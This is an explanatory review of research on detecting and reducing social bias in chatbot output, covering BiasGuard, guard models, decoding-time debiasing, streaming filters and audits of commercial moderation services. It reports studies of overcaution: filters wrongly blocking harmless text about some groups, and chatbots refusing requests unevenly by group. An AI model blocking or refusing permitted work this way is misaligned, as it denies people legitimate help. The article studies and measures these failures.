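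The model then applies seven standards. One covers overgeneralisation, such as saying that a group "always" or "never" does something, and another is meant to prevent overprotective judgments. Others are much broader and cover vague wording, subjective words such as "better", and opinions without evidence. A film review could break all three without stereotyping anyone, so the earlier steps have to keep the model focused on groups.

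Fan and colleagues trained BiasGuard in two stages. First, a teacher model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) applied the rules to texts from ToxiGen and RedditBias, writing several chains of reasoning for each. The researchers checked its conclusions against the datasets' labels, then used the reasoning to train a 14-billion-parameter model, which became BiasGuard.

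The second stage used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The new model wrote eight answers for each text, with the randomness turned up so that they would differ. The researchers paired answers that reached the correct label with answers that did not, and trained the model to minimise this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × log[P(right) ÷ P₀(right)] − β × log[P(wrong) ÷ P₀(wrong)] )

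P(right) is the probability the model now assigns to the answer with the correct label, including the reasoning in that answer, and P(wrong) is the same for the other answer. P₀ is the corresponding probability before this stage, which the researchers get from an unchanged copy of the model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to that copy.

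At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one. If β is 1, the number in the outer brackets becomes about 1.39, σ converts it to 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

The formula depends only on which answer got the label right, so training would reinforce even poor reasoning if it led to the correct label. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the model's reasoning, so a reviewer should be careful about treating it as the true explanation for a flag.

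### How much of the gain comes from the rules

Fan and colleagues tested BiasGuard on five datasets. Two of them, ToxiGen and RedditBias, also supplied its training texts, but the researchers set some texts aside for testing. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy, the percentage of texts that the model labelled correctly. The second is the percentage of false positives, which are unbiased texts that the model flagged. "DeepSeek" is the 32-billion-parameter model used as BiasGuard's teacher model.

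| Dataset | BiasGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with rules | DeepSeek with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 73.2 / 8.0 | 49.3 / 9.4 | 66.8 / 10.3 | 68.4 / 8.5 | 70.8 / 13.5 |
| Implicit Toxicity | 81.0 / 1.3 | 34.6 / 0.3 | 54.3 / 5.0 | 75.0 / 5.6 | 62.4 / 8.1 |
| SBIC | 74.0 / 13.2 | 58.4 / 22.0 | 58.0 / 40.4 | 80.8 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 0.0 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 71.3 / 12.5 | 49.1 / 2.7 | 62.1 / 16.1 | 70.9 / 16.5 | 68.0 / 11.2 |
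| RedditBias | 79.3 / 8.9 | 57.5 / 11.6 | 53.9 / 16.7 | 75.0 / 10.0 | 71.6 / 11.3 |

The false positive rate appears to be a share of all the texts, because it never exceeds a model's total error rate. If so, the remaining errors are missed bias. A classifier can keep its false positives low by flagging very few texts. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false positives on Implicit Toxicity, but it must have missed bias in about 65% of the texts.

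BiasGuard had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets. But it led GPT-4o with rules by only 0.3 points on the Gab Hate Corpus, and RedditBias was one of its training sources. Implicit Toxicity is the only dataset outside its training data on which it had a clear lead, 81.0 to 75.0.

Most of the improvement over ordinary prompting came from the rules, which anyone can paste into a prompt. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Implicit Toxicity from 54.3 to 75.0 and its average over the five datasets from 59.0 to 74.0. BiasGuard averaged 75.7. The rules also raised the average of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, from 50.5 to 72.4.

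On SBIC, a collection of offensive and harmless posts, the rules raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 51.6% to 93.6% and reduced its false positives from 46.0% to zero. BiasGuard, which had the DeepSeek model as its teacher, reached only 74.0% on SBIC. It beat its teacher on the other four datasets with fewer than half as many parameters, so it should take less compute to run.

For most developers, it would make sense to start by writing good rules for a general-purpose model. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old by late 2026. A company can move a prompt to a newer model in minutes, but it would have to repeat BiasGuard's training for each new model. The training is worth considering if the company checks enough text for the savings from a smaller model to matter.

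It is less clear why rules worked so much better here than in the benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues. Their policy also exempted text that challenges a stereotype, yet Llama 3.1 8B flagged most of the unbiased texts. One likely reason is that they prompted models to give only the category numbers, while BiasGuard's rules require a step-by-step analysis. The two teams also used different mixes of texts, so comparing their results cannot establish the reason.

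BiasGuard writes out its reasoning, so a user would have to wait while it generates up to 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. DeBERTa can finish in about a tenth of a second because it produces no text.

Both studies also show that a classifier can do badly outside the dataset it was trained on. A classifier trained on ToxiGen scored 90.3% on that dataset and 41.3% on Implicit Toxicity. DeBERTa's score could drop similarly on a chatbot's responses, which have little in common with posts from Reddit or Gab.

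### Guard models on chatbot responses

There is much less evidence on how these classifiers perform on chatbot responses. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) presents a tool that marks generalisations, unfairness and stereotypes in the responses of different models. The tool uses a small classifier whose creators report an average F1 of 80 on the dataset they built for it. The tool's developers used the classifier unchanged and relied on that published score, so they do not report how often it is right about chatbot responses.

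*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) examined whether compressing a language model to save memory changes its bias, using Llama Guard 3 to label the generated responses. To check the guard model, a graduate student labelled 400 of the responses without seeing Llama Guard 3's labels. When Llama Guard 3 indicated that a response was no safer or less safe after compression, the student's labels agreed 88% of the time.

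That result is better than its scores on StereoSet or BBQ suggest, although it rests on one person's judgement and on a mixture of texts that the researchers chose. They also tested another guard model, Qwen3Guard. Its "unsafe" verdicts were more reliable than Llama Guard 3's, but its performance fell more when it had to detect a change between two responses.

Detecting a change is harder because an error on either response can spoil the comparison. If a guard model labels 90% of responses correctly and its errors are independent, its accuracy in detecting whether two responses should have different labels falls to 82%. The same problem affects anyone who uses a guard model to score a counterfactual test.

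IBM has worked on social bias for several years. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) describes a dedicated detector with 62% precision and 72% recall on implicit hate speech. IBM's Granite Guardian, a guard model for many kinds of harm, has a category for social bias.

*Granite Guardian* (2024) defines that category as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. Its example of a biased response is mild. A chatbot, asked what qualities matter for leadership, replies that "Both physical and mental strength are important." The reply names no group, so it presumably counts as biased because it implies that disabled people make worse leaders. A filter strict enough to catch it would probably also block a lot of ordinary management advice.

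For the version released in April 2026, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* defines social bias more fully, as systemic prejudice, often rooted in stereotypes, that unfairly favours or disfavours certain groups. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text meets a criterion, and can write out its reasoning first. Developers can supply their own criteria, so they could try rules like BiasGuard's, but they would need to test them.

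On a group of general safety tests, the new version had an F1 of 79 without reasoning and 78 with it, compared with 81 for version 3.3 without reasoning. These tests cover many harms besides social bias, and the model card gives no separate score for it. Llama Guard 3's results show that a good score on hate or toxicity can reveal little about how well a classifier handles stereotypes. Reasoning made little difference overall, but the tests don't show whether it would help with social bias.

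IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, where slower results are acceptable. For services with stricter limits on speed or cost, it suggests a much smaller model, Granite-Guardian-HAP-38M, which detects hate, abuse and profanity but has no social bias category.

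## Checking each word as the model writes

GOV.UK Chat's developers found that a filter that needs the finished response interferes with displaying text as the model writes it. If a chatbot writes 20 words a second, such a filter would leave the screen blank for 15 seconds before a 300-word answer appeared. The check itself may add only a tenth of a second, as DeBERTa's did.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that if the developer displays words immediately and checks the response only at the end, the user may read harmful text before the software withdraws it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets developers choose between two modes. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrails by default delay each chunk of text until they have scanned it. In the other mode, the user sees each chunk immediately,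 and the guardrails block later chunks if the scan finds a problem.

Checking words as the model writes them can also change what comes next. Once a model has written "him" for a surgeon, it will usually keep the surgeon male for the rest of the story, so replacing that word immediately is easier than rewriting the story afterwards.

### A generator and a judge

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) tested ways to correct biased words as a model writes them. A process reward model scores each step of a task as well as the result. Researchers first used such models to check maths solutions, and Raheem treats each word as a step. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) had already applied this kind of scoring to bias, but its model scored steps of written reasoning rather than single words.

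In Raheem's system, one model, the generator, proposes a word. Another, the judge, reads the word in context and gives it two scores from 0 to 1, one for fairness and one for fluency. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary language model, with a prompt asking for the scores. The software combines them:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

Raheem set α to 0.6 for choosing between words. A word with a fairness of 0.9 and a fluency of 0.7 then scores 0.82. It beats a more natural word with a fairness of 0.3 and a fluency of 1, which scores 0.58.

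He compared three schemes. In Best-of-N, the generator proposes several words and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In Sequential, the generator proposes one word, and if its fairness is below 0.8, the judge writes a short critique, for example that the word implies surgeons must be male. The generator then proposes a replacement, and the two repeat this up to five times.

In Constitutional, the generator checks its own word against eight written principles, one for each category of bias, and revises the word if it finds a violation. Raheem presents this as an alternative that needs no judge. But in his experiments the judge still decided whether each revision was better than the original, so the results don't show how well the generator would do alone.

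### Filling in one word

The first test had 200 fill-in-the-blank sentences, half in English and half in Urdu, designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini and three much smaller models filled the blanks. The table gives the English results, with fairness first and fluency second.

| Generator | No check | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 / 0.954 | 0.573 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.988 | 0.759 / 0.994 |
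| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 / 0.960 | 0.521 / 0.938 | 0.920 / 0.977 | 0.567 / 0.923 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 / 0.934 | 0.511 / 0.938 | 0.865 / 0.995 | 0.675 / 0.992 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 / 0.839 | 0.510 / 0.910 | 0.883 / 0.971 | 0.653 / 0.970 |

Sequential had the highest fairness for every model, and fluency rose too. It also did best in Urdu, where it raised fairness from about 0.6 to between 0.84 and 0.92. Qwen's fluency in Urdu rose from 0.542 without checking to 0.914 with Sequential. The small models probably benefited from critiques written by a stronger model.

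Best-of-N slightly reduced fairness for the three small models in English. Raheem attributes this to the models proposing nearly the same word each time, which left the judge little to choose from. Software with direct access to the model could instead take the eight most likely tokens from a single prediction, which would always be different from each other. That version might do better, but Raheem only tested repeated requests.

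Sequential leads partly because it revises a word until the judge scores that word at least 0.8 for fairness, and the same judge gives the final score. No person rated any of the words, so the results are much better evidence that generators can satisfy this judge than that readers would find the text fairer.

### Writing twenty words

For open-ended text, each model continued ten English prompts by 20 words, with a check at every word. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, Sequential and Constitutional raised fairness from 0.46 to about 0.65 and kept fluency above 0.78. The small models' fluency fell sharply, to as low as 0.14 for Llama with Best-of-N. Raheem thinks that stopping at every word keeps a weak model from planning a sentence, and suggests checking whole sentences instead.

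One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room and breaks off after the nurses "immediately looked to". Without a check, GPT-4o-mini continued with "him for guidance", and the judge gave the text 0.30 for fairness. Sequential and Constitutional both changed "him" to "her" and scored 1.00.

But the prompt does not support "her" any more than "him". Under the definition Google used for Translate, both would count as biased. A system that always made this change would make every such surgeon a woman, which is also a representational imbalance. One version with the gate described below wrote "them", which also scored 1.00 and adds no gender.

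Disability and religion improved least. Some of the prompts describe prejudice. In one, a father brings his baby daughter to a clinic and the receptionist "seemed visibly surprised because". A natural continuation would be that the receptionist had expected the mother, which reports a stereotype without endorsing it. A judge that gives this continuation a low score would push the model away from writing about prejudice at all.

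### When a gate saves work

Most words, such as "the" or "walked", can't plausibly express a stereotype, so Raheem added a gate that lets them skip the full scheme. After proposing a word, the generator answers a yes-or-no question about whether the word could reinforce a stereotype in this context. The word goes through unless the answer is yes, in which case the full scheme runs.

Raheem measures the cost in passes, meaning runs of a model. Proposing the word takes one generator pass and the gate takes another, so the expected number per word is:

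expected generator passes = 2 + φΔ

Here φ is the share of words for which the gate fires, and Δ is the number of extra passes needed each time it does. GPT-4o-mini's gate fired on 13% of words, so if Δ is 8, the scheme would need 2 + 0.13 × 8, or about 3, passes per word. Gemma 3's gate fired on 95.5% of words, which gives about 9.6 passes per word.

Running the same scheme on every word without a gate would take 1 + 8 = 9 passes, so Gemma's gate would make the system slower. In general, the gate saves generator passes only if φ is less than 1 − 1/Δ (87.5% in this example). If Δ is 1 or less, the gate never saves any.

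Sequential needed so few revisions that it was in roughly that position. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate raised its average generator passes per word from 1.08 to 2.21 and reduced its judge passes from 1.15 to 0.51. The gate was therefore worthwhile only if a judge pass cost more than about 1.8 times as much as a generator pass, as it might if the generator ran on a phone and the judge on a distant server.

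Qwen's gate fired on only 6.5% of words, which could mean that it picked the right ones or that it missed a lot of bias. With GPT-4o-mini, the gated schemes generally improved fairness less than the full ones.

The pass counts also understate the computation required, because Raheem counts each request as one pass. A language model makes a pass for every token it writes, and a critique contains many tokens. Waiting for replies could be an even bigger problem. If each judge request took half a second, Sequential without the gate would add nearly two minutes to a 200-word answer.

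### BiasFilter ranks longer passages

Checking longer passages requires far fewer judgements. In the main test in *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model writes up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens. The software scores them for fairness, keeps the best four and has the model extend those. It repeats this until the text reaches 512 tokens, then shows the user the highest-scoring version.

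To build the scorer, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 30,000 texts for bias on a scale from 0 to 99. They paired the most and least biased texts written for each prompt. After people checked the pairs, the researchers kept 4,195 with clearly different ratings. They then trained a model on these pairs with the same preference formula that BiasGuard uses.

The fairness reward compares the probabilities this trained model gives to tokens with those from an unchanged copy. If training doubled a token's probability, the token adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the passage's reward, and if training halved it, the token subtracts the same amount. The software weights these contributions by position and adds them up.

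GPT-4 also rated the final texts for bias. When the models continued texts about gender, BiasFilter reduced the average rating from 15.8 to 9.3 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 6.7 for GPT-4o. In conversations about age, Llama's average barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.1. The rating instructions define anything below 40 as essentially neutral, so these averages were acceptable even without BiasFilter. The scorer had learned from GPT-4's ratings, so it may miss the same biases that GPT-4 misses.

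Cheng and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity indicates better fluency, and it fell for most models. But a fluent response can still fail to answer the question. In one example, a user asks for three possible reasons why women are often associated with sewing. The unfiltered response says that women have been "less capable in technical or industrial fields". The BiasFilter response leaves out this claim, but it says that biology should not dictate social roles instead of giving the three reasons.

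Cheng and colleagues found that a passage length of about 128 tokens worked best. Longer passages gave the scorer too little influence, and shorter ones took more computing. Even at 128, the model may write 4,096 tokens to deliver 512. The software also keeps four versions until the end, so it can't start displaying the answer until it has chosen one. Keeping only the best passage at each step would let it display the answer sooner, but a good opening might then lead to a biased ending with no alternative left.

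### Stopping a response midway

A streaming filter checks the response as the model writes it and stops the model when it finds a problem. This takes much less computation than generating alternative responses, but stopping early leaves the user with an unfinished answer.

An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to checking unfinished responses because it has learned from complete texts. Li and colleagues trained one based on the language model Qwen2.5 7B. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it read them in full, but about 37% when it judged them as they appeared. Their own monitor, trained on labels for individual tokens, wrongly stopped about 2%. On average, it needed to read only the first 18% of a response.

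Once the monitor has flagged a set number of tokens, it stops the model. Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98%, but it reduced recall from about 99% to 91% and let the user see more harmful text before the model stopped.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes two errors specific to streaming. The filter can stop a response that would have turned out to be harmless, or it can stop a harmful response after the user has already read the harmful part. Answers about stereotypes seem especially prone to the first error. If a model is writing "Many Victorian doctors believed that women were too delicate to study, but they had no good evidence", a filter that stops it at "study" cuts off the correction.

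Checking a sentence at a time gives the filter more context than checking each word. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each short chunk in a hidden buffer and checks it while the model writes the next one. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one removes nearly all the delay. An average response in the test had 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the user would wait an extra 576 milliseconds. A model writing 160 tokens a second takes about 62 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. Only the final check delays the response, by 36 milliseconds.

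These tests measured harm in general, including instructions for crimes. A filter that does well on them could still do poorly on stereotypes, as Llama Guard 3 did.

### What the judge overlooks

A story can express a stereotype even if none of its individual words does. Suppose a brother inherits the family company while his sister plans the party to celebrate. "Company" and "party" are both harmless words, so a gate would have no good reason to fire on either. A judge that rereads the story might detect the pattern by the end, but replacing the last word would not fix it, and a user reading along would already have seen the rest. Raheem also warns that if a model has learned to associate a group with lower competence, its output will express that association in other ways when a filter suppresses particular words.

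A judge that shares the generator's bias will approve the biased word. If both models associate surgeons with men, "him" will score well and won't trigger a revision. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, looked for such bias in 16 reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. Twelve of the 16 significantly preferred stereotypical sentences about gender to ones that contradicted the stereotype, and 12 did so for occupation. None significantly preferred the contradicting sentences in either category.

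An average score can hide bias. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, chose the stereotype in about 64% of the gender pairs but avoided it in about 57% of the race pairs. Such opposing preferences nearly cancelled out, so its overall score was close to neutral.

The judge that avoids stereotypes most strongly may steer the generator off topic. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, that share fell to about 13%, but the model then slightly preferred stereotypes overall. Developers therefore need to test a judge with the exact prompt it will receive in the live system.

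## ShieldGemma and moderation services: biased text let through, harmless text blocked

A developer who doesn't want to build a judge can use a ready-made filter. Google's ShieldGemma is a guard model that anyone can download, and several technology companies run moderation services that score customers' text. Researchers have found serious errors in both. ShieldGemma let biased replies through when the user was polite, and the moderation services flagged a lot of harmless text, especially text about certain groups.

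### Biased replies in polite conversations

Many tests of bias in longer conversations follow a script, so the simulated user sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play the user instead. They gave it a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and it asked the chatbot a related question, then wrote each follow-up to fit the conversation so far. The researchers told it to avoid explicit negative stereotypes, and they did not show the chatbot the stereotype behind the questions.

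The researchers tested six models with 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini also judged each reply. It was told to count a reply as biased if it expressed the stereotype or made the stereotype seem more reasonable, but not if it mentioned the stereotype only to reject it.

Within five turns, 9% to 26% of the conversations contained a biased reply, depending on the model and the simulated user's instructions. When the researchers asked about the stereotype in a single direct question, only 2% to 13% of the replies were biased. In ten-turn conversations, another 8% to 11% had their first biased reply after the fifth turn. Biased replies seldom came in long runs, and some conversations returned to bias after an unbiased reply, so a filter has to check every turn.

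The researchers then ran ShieldGemma on the finished conversations. It gave every user message and every reply a score from 0 to 1. If either score in a turn reached 0.5, they counted that turn and all later ones as blocked, as if the service had ended the conversation. They sorted the remaining turns into biased and unbiased.

On FairMT-Bench, an older scripted test, ShieldGemma had blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. In the polite conversations, the share it blocked grew more slowly and stayed lower, and some of the turns it let through contained biased replies.

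Much of the difference probably comes from the user's messages. In the two most hostile parts of FairMT-Bench, where the scripted user makes false claims about a group or keeps objecting to fair answers, the user's messages scored an average of 0.54 and 0.65. In the two versions of the polite test, they averaged 0.13 and 0.15. The chatbots' replies averaged 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model.

When the script planted false claims, Qwen3 8B gave a biased reply in 89% of conversations, but its replies scored only 0.09 on average. ShieldGemma could still stop many of those conversations because of what the user had written. If the user writes nothing offensive, the filter has to recognise the bias in the reply itself.

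That can be hard even for a person. One user asked a chatbot whether it was a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth. The chatbot answered "Yes, that's a valid concern" and listed money, stress and changes in lifestyle. GPT-4o-mini and most of the human annotators labelled this biased, presumably because it agrees with a negative view of children. But it would also be ordinary advice to someone deciding whether to have a child, and I doubt many users would complain if a filter let it through.

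Some of the bias that ShieldGemma missed may be a matter of opinion. Three of the paper's authors labelled 125 replies, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o-mini's on 79% of them. Chance would produce much of that agreement, because most replies were unbiased. The researchers also scored the replies against ShieldGemma's hate speech policy, which fits mild stereotypes poorly, as did the Meta policy used with Llama Guard.

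### Five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries. Customers mostly use such services to check posts and comments, but OpenAI also uses its own to filter ChatGPT. The Perspective moderation service comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.

The table shows the results on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit, while SBIC focuses on posts that imply a stereotype. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful.

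| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

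Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts on SBIC. Google's service caught nearly all the hateful comments in Civil Comments, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, the AI-written dataset, Perspective flagged just 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

The errors also varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless texts. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

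### Whose harmless text the filters block

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) looked only at false alarms. They tested the OpenAI, Google and Perspective services, along with Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Their seven datasets contained 543,859 posts and comments and 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes.

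They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for young teenagers. This was a cheap way to get labels, and a cautious one, since a plot summary is usually milder than the film. For each of nine groups, they then calculated:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ overall false positive rate

A value of 2 means the filter wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general. The table shows the group with the highest value for each of the three filters that give a yes-or-no verdict. "Non-Christian" covers all other religions.

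| Filter | Texts | Overall false positive rate | Worst-affected group | Speech suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Posts and comments | 20% | Non-Christian | 2.19 |
| OpenAI | Longer texts | 3% | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | Posts and comments | 20% | White | 2.33 |
| Llama Guard | Longer texts | 6% | Non-Christian | 2.35 |
| Claude | Posts and comments | 60% | White | 1.97 |
| Claude | Longer texts | 8% | Men | 2.96 |

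Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless longer texts about men. The choice of films is a likelier explanation than bias against men. The researchers identified films about men partly from lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, which probably include a lot of battles. When they read a sample of the false alarms on longer texts, violence was the most common theme for four of the five filters. They acknowledge that such differences in content mean they can't attribute the errors only to the group a text is about.

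The result for non-Christian religions is more convincing. All five filters were more likely to flag harmless texts about these religions or gave them higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for length, slurs, other groups mentioned and dataset type.

Filters tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. A developer who tested only the hate category would therefore miss many of the false alarms on texts about disability.

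### Refusing for one group and complying for another

A chatbot can also treat groups unequally before any filter checks its answer, by refusing a request about one group and fulfilling the same request about another. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset, varied the target across 41 groups, and sent the requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one example, the model refuses to list stereotypes about Mexicans but lists several about the French.

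GPT-4o refused 430 of the 800 requests regardless of which of the 21 nationalities they were about. For the other 370, it produced at least some of the harmful text about one or more nationalities. Llama refused only 292 regardless of nationality.

A model might refuse a request once in 21 attempts by chance, so these counts alone don't prove bias. But the refusals were not spread evenly across groups. Mexicans were among the three most-refused nationalities for every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Among religions, models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Requests about heterosexuals succeeded more often than those about people of any other sexual orientation.

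Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women. GPT-4o's differences by gender could have been due to chance, but every other combination of model and characteristic showed a statistically significant difference. Turning on Gemini's separate safety filter at a lenient setting changed little, so its uneven refusals probably came from the model itself.

Refusals also differed in length. When a model refused a request for every group, its refusals about men were the longest on average. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 111 tokens for requests about gender, enough to explain the objection, but only 20 for requests about nationality, enough for little more than an apology.

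Some responses included a disclaimer and then did what the user asked. For example, one essay on why Canadians shouldn't have important jobs at technology companies began with a statement that it was not meant to perpetuate stereotypes. The software that sorted the responses often failed to distinguish those with disclaimers from full compliance, so its counts of outright refusals are more reliable than its counts of the other two types.

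All these requests were harmful, so the models were right to refuse those about Mexicans and should also have refused those about the French. The test doesn't show whether the models also refuse harmless requests about Mexicans.

### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

A classifier can learn from its training data to block text containing certain words, without anyone putting those words on a list. Hartmann and colleagues looked at sentences in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, that contain ordinary words for minority groups and women. Annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hateful, and 97% of those with words such as "Muslim" and "Islam".

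A classifier trained on those sentences could get 97% of them right by flagging every one, without learning much about what makes a sentence hateful. It would then flag every harmless sentence about Muslims too. Most of the companies don't disclose their training data, but Hartmann and colleagues found signs of this shortcut when they changed only the group in a sentence. "Being Muslim is fun" had an average score of 0.42 across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". A filter with a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the sentence about Muslims.

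The researchers also hid individual words to see how much each contributed to a false alarm. "Gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were among the words that raised scores most. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts and helped them get through.

The shortcut also fails when a hateful sentence names no group. One sentence in ToxiGen ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist but contains no slur or name of a race. Similarly, a filter can miss biased replies in polite conversations because the chatbot may simply agree with a question.

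For some groups, the effect is reversed. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, lower than the 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too little hate against Asian and Latino people, which would also explain why the services miss more of it. Uneven training data could explain selective refusal too, but Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate its cause.

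### One threshold, unequal errors

Suppose a filter adds 0.2 to the score of any text that mentions Muslims but adds nothing for Lutherans. The table gives invented scores for ten texts about each group. The texts in the two rows are equally harmless or biased, so their scores differ only by the added 0.2.

| Group | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of biased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lutherans | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
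| Muslims | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |

With the same threshold of 0.5 for every group, the filter flags none of the harmless texts about Lutherans (a false positive rate of 0%) and misses two of the five biased ones (a false negative rate of 40%). For texts about Muslims, it catches all the biased ones (a false negative rate of 0%) but wrongly flags two of the five harmless ones (a false positive rate of 40%).

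Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch all the biased texts about Lutherans. It would also flag every text about Muslims, harmless or not.

### The argument over a lower threshold

The case for a lower threshold is that missed hate harms the people it targets and can drive them away from a service. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to be cautious, since generative AI has hurt people. But a cautious filter also removes text by and about the people it is meant to protect. A gay teenager might see fewer insulting replies but also find that the chatbot won't finish a story about coming out.

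On a public forum, one missed insult can reach thousands of readers, which is a reason to block borderline text. A chatbot's reply usually reaches one person, who has often asked about the group deliberately. I think blocking harmless text should therefore count as a more serious error in a chatbot than on a forum, except where the chatbot writes text for publication.

Whether a lower threshold would help also depends on how well the filter ranks texts. On ToxiGen, Perspective scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. It missed three-quarters of the hate mainly because its threshold was too high for that dataset, so lowering it would be sensible. Google's service ranks such pairs correctly only 65% of the time, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

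Hida and colleagues tested only a threshold of 0.5, so it isn't clear how many more biased replies a lower threshold would catch in polite conversations. Average reply scores were 0.10 or less, so a threshold low enough to catch the biased replies might also block many ordinary ones.

Companies could at least tell customers what to expect. Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave real guidance on choosing a threshold. Its documentation explains, for example, that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7, because the score measures how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

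### Auditing each group separately

An audit that reports both error rates for each group would expose the problem in the invented example and may encourage companies to fix it. Jigsaw has published research on such bias for years, and its Perspective service had the most even results in the study by Proebsting and colleagues, with a worst value of 1.58. But Perspective also missed 75.4% of the hate in ToxiGen, so an audit that checked only for equal false alarms would have made it look better than it was.

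OpenAI tried to correct the shortcut by training its service on short template sentences with different group names inserted. On similar sentences, the service then flagged almost no harmless text about seven of the nine groups, but it still flagged harmless sentences about LGBT people at 3.59 times the overall rate. On the ordinary posts and comments, it continued to flag harmless texts about non-Christian religions at more than twice the overall rate, so the training only partly carried over to natural writing.

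Audits need enough examples of each group, which can be hard to find. Hartmann and colleagues had only 31 suitable sentences about disability for their word-swapping test, too few for a firm conclusion. Combining groups gives larger samples but can hide errors. Proebsting and colleagues put Black and Asian people in one "non-white" category, although Hartmann and colleagues found that the services treat the two groups differently.

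After an audit, a developer could set a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 0.7 for texts about Muslims would give both groups the same error rates. But the software would have to identify which group a text is about, and many texts mention several. Someone could also add "Muslim" to an insult about Lutherans to get the higher threshold.

### Giving the filter more context

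Hartmann and colleagues recommend testing whether filters make fewer errors when given information about who is speaking, to whom and about what. Their analysis of the services' mistakes supports this. Two of them read 928 false alarms and marked 9% to 17% as "unsure", depending on the service, sometimes because they needed more context to decide whether the text was hateful.

For a chatbot, the easiest context to add is the user's question. With it, the filter could detect that a reply like "Yes, that's a valid concern" agrees with a stereotype. A developer could combine this with rules like BiasGuard's.

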